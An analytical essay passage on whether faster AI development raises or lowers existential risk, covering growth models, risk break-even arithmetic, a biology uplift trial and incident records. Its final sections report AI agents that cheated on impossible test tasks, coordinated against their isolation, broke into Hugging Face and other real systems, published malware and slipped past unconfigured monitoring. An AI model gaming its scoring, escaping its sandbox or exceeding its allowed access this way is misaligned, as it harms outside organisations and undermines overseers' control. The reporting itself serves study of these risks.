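The case for speed therefore needs a reason to expect safety later. Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason in his 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and he has since rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

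In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that there is no safety policy and that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which rises forever. If the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough, speeding up the whole path reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain eventually, whether or not development temporarily speeds up. Either way, faster development doesn't reduce humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower there, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough such resets would presumably end in disaster.

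This reasoning concerns whether a catastrophe *ever* happens, but people also care about when. A world that stopped developing technology and faced a constant 0.001% risk of catastrophe each year would be certain to suffer one eventually, but on average it would last 100,000 years first. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. Calls for caution are usually associated with people who care about the distant future.

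To explain why the hazard might fall, they add a government that can trade consumption for safety. Their hazard function is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β.

*A* is the level of technology, measured by how much it would allow people to consume, and *x* is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard, α sets how strongly technology raises it, and β sets how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

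In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption where it was and put all the gains into safety, *x* halves. Halving *x* would by itself cut the hazard to a quarter, but the new technology doubles the hazard, so the net effect is to halve it.

Richer societies choose more safety in this model partly because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. With the values in the simulation, each doubling of consumption adds about 29% less to well-being than the doubling before it. Richer people also lose more if civilisation ends, because their lives are better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a similar "pivot to safety" in earlier growth models and finds it consistent with the data.

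The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. While people are relatively poor, they give up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are wealthy enough, they begin to make sacrifices for safety, and the hazard falls even though each new technology would otherwise make the world more dangerous.

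The simulation starts in 1949 with economic growth of 2% a year. Its hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would mainly skip ten years at roughly today's hazard.

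Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the dates aren't forecasts. It is more doubtful that people would give up as much as the model requires. In the long run, the share of potential output that they consume falls towards zero, although total consumption keeps growing because technology grows faster than that share falls. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, the world would have to change its priorities enormously to follow the path in the model.

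### Assumptions that reverse the result

Some changes to the model make survival impossible however fast technology develops. If α is at least as large as β, technology creates danger faster than people can buy protection without cutting their consumption. Survival is also impossible if the value people place on extra consumption doesn't fall fast enough as they get richer, because they then never spend enough on safety. In some of these cases, faster growth can bring catastrophe sooner.

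Other changes make speed itself harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, by multiplying the hazard by the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, as in the first two rows of the table. If ζ is more than 1, each technology carries more risk the faster it arrives. They accept that there may then be a limit to how fast we should grow, but say that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. This passage is from the latest version of their paper, as reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post.

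For example, suppose that the risk from each of the ten technologies rises smoothly with speed and doubles when development is five times as fast, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.4. The safest pace is then to develop all ten over about 55 years, with a total risk of about 17%, and going either faster or slower is riskier.

Once a society is making sacrifices, faster progress leads it to make larger ones. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration would raise total risk only if ζ exceeded 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats one safety measure as protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does work this way, because it covers every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

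The assumption most open to challenge is that governments choose well. The government in the model may care little about the distant future, but it must weigh consumption against safety correctly by its own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of this. If governments failed badly enough for long enough, slowing technology could reduce the total risk.

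Rivalry is one reason to expect such a failure. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. This is a serious gap in the model, because growth makes it easier to give up consumption but not to fall behind a military rival. The United States and the Soviet Union grew much richer during the Cold War, and both built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also mentions that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

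Companies racing to build AI face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely when advanced AI arrives. Giving each firm more resources also brings AI sooner, but whether this makes it more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms. The effect of speed on risk therefore depends on why development is faster. A laboratory probably takes more risks if it moves faster because it has cut its safety team, but not necessarily if it has better equipment.

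The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model for a different reason. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he argued that it tied existential risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer hazard function answers this objection because it includes technology directly. But it does so only if spending on safety can offset the dangers of a technology that people continue to develop.

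In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the argument favours faster AI only under three conditions. AI must soon speed up technology across the board. The hazard must depend mainly on the level of technology, or rise not much more than in proportion to the speed of technological development. Governments must balance consumption and safety well. They add that the argument doesn't show how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or whether to slow particular kinds of AI research.

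### A century in a decade

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a simple example in which faster technology is disastrous. They suppose that policies and safety tools improve over time, whatever the level of technology. Danger is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the accumulated hazard never exceeds 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the accumulated hazard grows without limit and the chance is zero. Safety improves on the same schedule in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how fast technology grows.

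People who worry about the speed of AI usually argue that institutions need time to notice a danger, agree on what it is, write rules and learn whether the rules work. If institutions learn at a roughly fixed pace, they argue, faster technology leaves people less prepared for each new danger.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In a newsletter summary for Forethought, their research organisation, they estimate that the intellectual work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its output kept growing twentyfold a year, it would do 20% as much after one year and four times as much as people after two.

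Progress doesn't rise in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find, but growth on this scale could still bring rapid progress even if returns diminish a lot. The post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that very rapid progress should follow even if AI doesn't improve itself, developers soon stop adding computing power, and their methods improve more slowly. The key condition is that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers". If AI can design experiments but people must still build the equipment, grow the cells and wait for the results, progress could be far slower than the growth in intellectual work suggests.

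Technology may speed up while human thought and political institutions do not, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration". If all three ran ten times as fast, nothing would be harder to manage. At ten times the usual speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol. If governments took as long to respond to a danger during a decade of accelerated technology, the decade would end before they acted. The abstract of their paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a rapid succession of decisions that would be hard to reverse, including how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that use AI to hold power.

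In the hazard model, developing the ten technologies in 10 years instead of 100 would avoid 90 years of state risk. This would reduce total risk only if the risk from developing each technology stayed below about 1.9%, which is less than double its risk at the slower pace. Nobody has measured how much haste would raise that risk, but people could plausibly make at least twice as many serious mistakes with a tenth of the time to learn.

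In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, when people discover a technology's effects by using it more, from learning by waiting, when the effects become visible with time. Chlorofluorocarbons had been on sale for about four decades before chemists recognised the danger to the ozone layer. Much heavier use in that time would have done more damage before anyone knew what to look for. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm may gain more from a technology than society does, or bear less of the harm, and scaling the technology up is irreversible. Under these conditions, the regulator's best protection against the worst case is to limit how fast the firm can expand and adjust the limit as evidence comes in.

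But a frightening event can speed up institutional decisions that would otherwise take decades. The American and Soviet governments went without a direct communications link for the whole Cold War until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then set one up within a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy responds fully to the level of technology, while under the fixed timetable it doesn't respond at all, and the record lies between the two. However, a response driven by fear comes only after a near miss or a disaster, and faster technological development leaves less time before the next one.

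### Rapid capability, slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform the world so abruptly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. "Normal" here means that people and institutions can remain in control while they adapt.

Their argument depends on separating several stages. Researchers invent methods that make AI more capable, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Research can advance very fast while the later stages remain slow. For example, factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they only replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned factories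 and retrained workers to make use of a motor at each machine.

Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a system that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives them time to learn.

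If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many risks depend on how quickly AI is adopted. An AI system that could run a power grid adds little danger to the grid while the operators refuse to connect it. Gradual adoption could let institutions learn from each stage before moving to the next, and the comparison with a century compressed into a decade would be misleading. This is a good reply to the claim that rapid gains in capability must cause equally rapid changes in society.

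This reply is weaker when a few users are enough to create the danger. The atomic bomb devastated two cities within a month of its first test, without being widely adopted. A small group could use AI to design a pathogen even if most hospitals and banks had never bought the system, and a company could lose control of a model before selling it to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a capability isn't the same as the power to cause harm, and they favour making society more resilient against misuse. That would help, but vaccines and other defences also take time to prepare, and the most reckless users could act before they are ready.

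### What the measurements show

Current figures for AI fit this picture of rapid capability and slower adoption. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of under four minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

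That last figure is a lower limit because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear success criteria, so the trend may not hold for negotiating a treaty or running a biology laboratory. A system that fails half the time is also of little use where failure has serious consequences.

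Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. It reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its data show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. On this measure, progress sped up around 2024 and has since continued at a steady pace, although people often describe it as still accelerating. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of power, so nobody can say how many points separate a system that helps biology students from one that could help them make a weapon.

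The US Census Bureau measures adoption by asking businesses whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. The survey counts a firm that occasionally drafts an email with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so it doesn't measure how much firms depend on AI.

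These measurements support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability can advance well ahead of ordinary use. They are less informative about whether AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, because AI could speed up science by spreading through research organisations alone, which are a tiny fraction of the firms in the survey. Neither METR nor Epoch measures technology as a whole, which is what *A* stands for in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function. AI could keep improving at its present rate for several years while medicine, energy and weapons changed no faster than before.

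## Could AI lower other existential risks by more than it adds?

Advanced AI could reduce the danger from pandemics, nuclear war and other causes while adding a danger of its own. Whether it would make the world safer overall depends on how large the other risks are and how much AI would reduce them.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that AI itself causes an existential catastrophe, for example because people lose control of it. Let *r* be the probability of one from any other cause in a world without AI, and let *q* be the share of *r* that remains in a world with AI. If AI helps a terrorist make a virus, that counts towards *q*, because the catastrophe would still be a pandemic.

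Without AI, the total risk is *r*. With AI, humanity has to survive both AI itself and whatever other risk remains. If the two are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *qr*), which is larger than *r* when

*p* > *r*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *qr*).

When the risks are small, the denominator is close to 1, so AI raises the total risk if it adds more risk than it removes.

Ord's estimates for the next hundred years put *p* at 10% and *r* at about 9%.

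| Effect of AI on the other risks | *q* | Total risk with AI (9% without) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all of them | 0 | 10% |
| Halves them | 0.5 | 14% |
| Leaves them unchanged | 1 | 18% |
| Makes them half as large again | 1.5 | 22% |

On these figures AI raises the century's risk however much protection it brings, because its own risk is larger than all the others together.

The case for AI is stronger over a longer period if *p* is a transition risk. A 9% risk in each of five centuries adds up to about 38%. An AI that removed all of that risk would cut the total from 38% to the 10% that comes from AI itself, and it would break even by removing only 18% of the 38%. But this assumes that people without AI would not make themselves any safer in five hundred years, and that people who survived the arrival of AI would never face a comparable danger from it again.

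The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower figures, which can support either conclusion. They put the risk from AI at 0.38% and the total at 1%, so *r* is about 0.62%, and AI would break even if it removed 61% of the other risk. But Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, also lists the superforecasters' medians for the other causes: 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.012% for engineered and natural diseases together, and 0.0043% for causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. These add up to only 0.09%, so removing all of them would not offset AI's 0.38%, which is four times as large.

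The gap is possible because forecasters answered a separate question about total risk. AI could lower the total if the missing half a percentage point is real risk from causes that nobody asked about, but not if it is a statistical artifact.

AI looks better if we count all disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, not just extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2.13% from AI and 9.05% in total, with nuclear war alone at 4%. AI would offset the risk it adds if it removed about 29% of the risk from other sources. Nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, so there is much more risk for AI to reduce at the lower threshold.

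Neither Ord nor the superforecasters estimated *r* for a world without AI. Ord's 10% for AI risk assumes a 50% chance that people build AI more intelligent than themselves this century. If they do, he puts the risk at 20%, which is the figure to use when comparing worlds with and without AI. His 9% for the other risks is an average over futures with AI, which might reduce those risks, and futures without it. If AI removed all the other risk wherever it was built, the 9% would come entirely from the half of futures without AI, and *r* in those futures would be about 18%. AI would then raise the total risk only from about 18% to 20%.

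The superforecasters' 0.38% likewise includes futures without advanced AI. Most of them answered a survey after the tournament, and the median estimate in that group rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. That 1% is more than the 0.62% left for all other causes after subtracting the AI risk from the total, so on this comparison AI would add more risk than it removed even if it eliminated every other risk before 2100.

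### Which risks matter most for *q*?

If AI helped with climate change or made nuclear war less likely, as people often suggest it could, the benefits would be enormous, but on Ord's figures *q* would hardly change. Ending the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would remove only about 3% of *r*, because nearly all of *r* comes from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen and other human-made risks.

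Nobody can measure AI's effect on unforeseen dangers, so engineered pandemics are the main place to look for evidence. Halving their risk would lower *q* to about 0.8, while doubling it would raise *q* to nearly 1.4.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Leading AI systems now outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners with real laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

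They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly split into 77 people who could use leading AI systems and the internet, and 76 who could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or gave them a written procedure. The AI systems ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

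Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

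AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people with AI, 69% grew human cells, compared with 55% of those without it. The group with AI also generally got further through the steps of each task. In an analysis added after the main one, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because people learn hands-on skills more easily by watching. The AI systems often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it helped, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

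This evidence is only a loose guide to *q*. Suppose, very crudely, that Ord's risk from engineered pandemics rose in proportion to beginners' success at a typical task. Before counting any protection from AI, a 1.4-fold increase would put *q* at about 1.15, and the range in the pooled analysis would put it between 0.9 and 1.6. But someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the steps together, and the trial tested none of this. The people most able to make a pathogen that threatened humanity are also probably trained biologists, perhaps in a state programme. AI may help them more than beginners, because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions.

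The systems in the trial are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do, and they mention newer systems, trained specifically for biology, that make fewer errors. Government evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have reported rapid improvement in both biology and hacking, but mostly in tests done on a computer. The trial is a reason not to assume that the gains in biology carry over fully to a laboratory. The gains in hacking should carry over better to real cyberattacks, which also take place on computers. A cyberattack is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe by itself, but it could corrupt a missile warning system or let someone steal a dangerous AI model.

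### Protective uses of AI

AI is already useful in vaccine research. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists could once find only through slow laboratory work. Vaccine designers use these shapes to choose which part of a virus to target. But design is often a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days out of eleven months.

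AI might do more by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, or by shortening trials and manufacturing. So far these are mainly hopes, and people would still have to do the physical work, which also limits how much AI can help an attacker.

AI has had some early success in detecting outbreaks, but without much effect. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports, warned its clients about an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, an alert network that relies on human specialists, issued a warning at about the same time. The pandemic happened despite both warnings because governments were slow to act on what they knew. Some researchers propose using AI to search sewage samples for unfamiliar genetic material, which might catch an engineered virus before anyone fell seriously ill. This would give governments more time to respond,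 but they would still have to act quickly.

The case for protection is stronger in software. In 2024 Google's researchers reported that an AI system had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before releasing the affected version. Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and each repair protects every user who installs it. But attackers can run similar systems on software already in use, and hospitals and power companies can take months to install a repair. So AI could make software safer in the long run but more dangerous for the first few years.

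Better decisions could lower nearly every risk, including those nobody has foreseen, and so could reduce *q* more than any vaccine. AI might check a missile warning against other evidence, help inspectors verify a treaty, or show leaders the likely results of a policy. There is very little evidence yet that it would do any of this reliably when the stakes are high. The beginners in the laboratory trial couldn't always tell when the AI was wrong, and a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might do no better. Armed forces could also use AI to react faster, leaving their opponents less time to discover a false alarm.

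### Developing the protection first

If the same technology brings both dangers and defences, the order in which they arrive matters. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. For example, a vaccine can prevent a catastrophe if it is ready before an engineered virus appears, but may not if it arrives two years later.

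Encryption is a real example. A large quantum computer could break the codes that protect online banking and credit cards, but Schiffer doubts that this adds much to existential risk, because mathematicians have already devised codes they expect such a computer could not break. They had decades of warning, and the main difficulty is switching to the new codes.

Other protective technologies are also dangerous. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection. The same technology could be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth, and since large impacts are rare, it might create more danger than it removed. For that reason, some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose developing it.

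AI is more like asteroid deflection than encryption, because the same capability can be used to protect people or to harm them. A system that finds software flaws in order to repair them also finds flaws that someone could exploit, and a model that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines could help design viruses. Developers can still help defenders act first, for example by giving software companies and public health agencies access to a new system before everyone else. That advantage lasts only until someone else builds or steals an equally capable system.

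### What would a year of delay achieve?

Lowering *p* would also improve the balance, and taking longer to build advanced AI might lower it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares what humanity would gain and lose from each year of delay.

McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022. He also guesses that each year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He compares this yearly reduction with the state risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar causes, which is about 0.003% a year on Ord's figures. The reduction is more than three hundred times as large, so he thinks humanity could wait a thousand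 years without building up much risk if these were the only other dangers.

New technologies other than AI are a stronger reason to hurry. McAleese adds up Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen and other human-made risks, and gets about 8% over the century. If AI came before these other technologies, it might help people through the transitions they bring. Since 8% is close to Ord's 10% for AI, McAleese concludes that delaying AI could either raise or lower total existential risk.

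But a year of delay exposes people to only one year of that risk. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the risk he expects a year of safety research to remove. Even if the whole 8% fell within the next ten years, each year of waiting would add about 0.8 points, still less than the research would remove. His numbers therefore support delay more clearly than his conclusion does.

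They do so because of the guess that safety research removes one point a year. The table shows the results for different guesses, assuming that the other risks are spread evenly and that AI ends all of them if it arrives safely.

| AI risk removed per year of safety research | Total risk if AI arrives now | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 27% | 4% |
| 0.1 points | 50% | 49% | 47% |
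| 0.02 points | 50% | 51% | 51% |

Delay is worthwhile as long as a year of research lowers the risk by at least about 0.04 percentage points. McAleese could therefore have overestimated the progress of safety research twentyfold and still have been right to prefer waiting, although the benefit would be small. If the starting risk were 10%, research would have to lower it by about 0.08 points a year for delay to be worthwhile.

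Yet progress could fall below that level. McAleese notes that safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a delay stopped anyone from building more capable systems, researchers might soon run out of useful experiments. They may also solve the easiest problems first, leaving the harder ones for later. And if computer chips kept getting cheaper during the delay, more organisations could build superintelligent AI when it ended, including some with no safety staff. In that case *p* could rise during the delay. The model is more useful for identifying what one has to estimate than for finding the answer.

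### Would AI end the dangerous period?

Existential risk may be high now but fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present danger. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. McAleese thinks superintelligent AI would end the danger either by causing a catastrophe or, if it shared humanity's goals, by being powerful enough to prevent any future ones.

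A reduction in other existential risks can outweigh everything else in the comparison. If the risk in each century is *s*, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − *s*)/*s* centuries on average. With AI, that number is multiplied by the chance of surviving AI's arrival, which Ord's figure puts at 90%.

| Future | Risk per century | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9% | 10 |
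| AI raises the later risk | 12% | 7 |
| AI halves the later risk | 4.5% | 19 |
| AI nearly ends the later risk | 0.1% | 900 |

If AI did reduce the risk to 0.1% a century, humanity could expect to last ninety times as long as it would without AI. Even with a 90% chance of catastrophe when AI arrives, humanity could expect to last a hundred centuries, ten times as long as without it. A claim with consequences this large needs good evidence, but this one rests mostly on a definition and an assumption. McAleese defines superintelligent AI as much smarter than the best human minds, assumes that it shares humanity's goals, and infers that it could and would remove every danger. But intelligence doesn't guarantee that a defence exists against every weapon, or that governments would let an AI system inspect their laboratories and dismantle their missiles.

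Thorstad explains why vast sacrifices to reduce existential risk now are worthwhile only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and avoiding a catastrophe in this one mainly gives people the chance to face the next. He compares someone who has a one-in-five chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die during the year, whatever they do about any particular day.

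Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply unconvincing. If risk is high because new technology is so destructive, he argues, it should keep rising as technology becomes more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he says they don't explain how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. He doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. He also doubts that growing wealth would end the danger, since each country would rather leave the cost of safety to the others.

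His paper sets aside the argument that AI would end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions. Some of his objections still apply to it. Advanced AI would keep inventing technologies, so it would have to find defences at least as fast as it found dangers, for as long as civilisation lasted. People who had learned to control the first superintelligent system would also have to control all its successors, including those that other people built.

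Other objections are weaker against AI. Thorstad argues that uniting the world could make existential risk at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, because several countries already contain a twentieth of the world's population. He considers this increase far too small. But countries keep nuclear weapons because their rivals have them, not because they undervalue foreigners' lives by a factor of twenty. A single authority would have no rivals, so it would lack this reason to keep them. AI might achieve some of this without a single authority if it could verify that every country was keeping an agreement. AI could also watch for dangers for centuries, which human institutions have rarely managed, because it wouldn't get bored or face elections.

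Bostrom has suggested that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage the risks, which resembles Russell's hope for a world government. Such an entity might prevent wars and engineered pandemics, but if it governed badly and nobody could remove it, it would create a permanent dystopia. The more completely it could control other people's dangerous technology, the harder it would be to correct. An increase in *p* would therefore offset part of the reduction in *qr*.

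AI might make the future safer by helping people live beyond the Earth. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to *High risk, low reward*, argues that humanity, like other species, is more likely to survive if it is spread widely. Distant settlements would protect humanity well against an asteroid or a pandemic on Earth, but much less well against a hostile AI system, which could travel wherever people could.

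Nobody can rule out that AI would end the dangerous period, and with so much at stake, even a modest chance of that is a serious reason to want AI eventually, though a much weaker reason to want it soon. If other risks are 9% a century, waiting ten years would mean a little under a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the meantime. If AI's own risk fell from 10% to below about 9.1% in those ten years, waiting would make humanity more likely to reach the safer future.

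## Is AI being handled more reliably than earlier dangerous technologies?

Delaying advanced AI makes it safer only if developers and governments use the time well, so their record so far matters. It also tests the fourth premise, that people will not become reliable as fast as AI makes them powerful. The record is short, since nearly all the serious incidents date from 2025 and 2026, and it concerns systems weaker than the ones the argument is about. But it is a record of AI itself, so learning from it doesn't require deciding whether AI resembles a bomb or a steam engine.

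### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can use software and act for long periods without further instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

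Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents searched Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI would score their answers. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

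The direct harm was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems. Nobody was hurt, unlike in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

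OpenAI's response to the early signs is more worrying. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and let the run continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service, which OpenAI repaired, and the tests resumed on 7 July, according to the company's technical report. OpenAI writes there that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. On 8 July the agents found another way out.

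Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but reaching that understanding took about eight weeks from the first sighting.

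OpenAI already had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had set up this kind of monitoring for the tests. As with the 2007 foot-and-mouth leak, people repaired the fault they had found and resumed work before the site was safe.

The breach was the worst of many incidents. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number doesn't measure how serious the other cases were, and it partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched its records afterwards.

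### Intrusions that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

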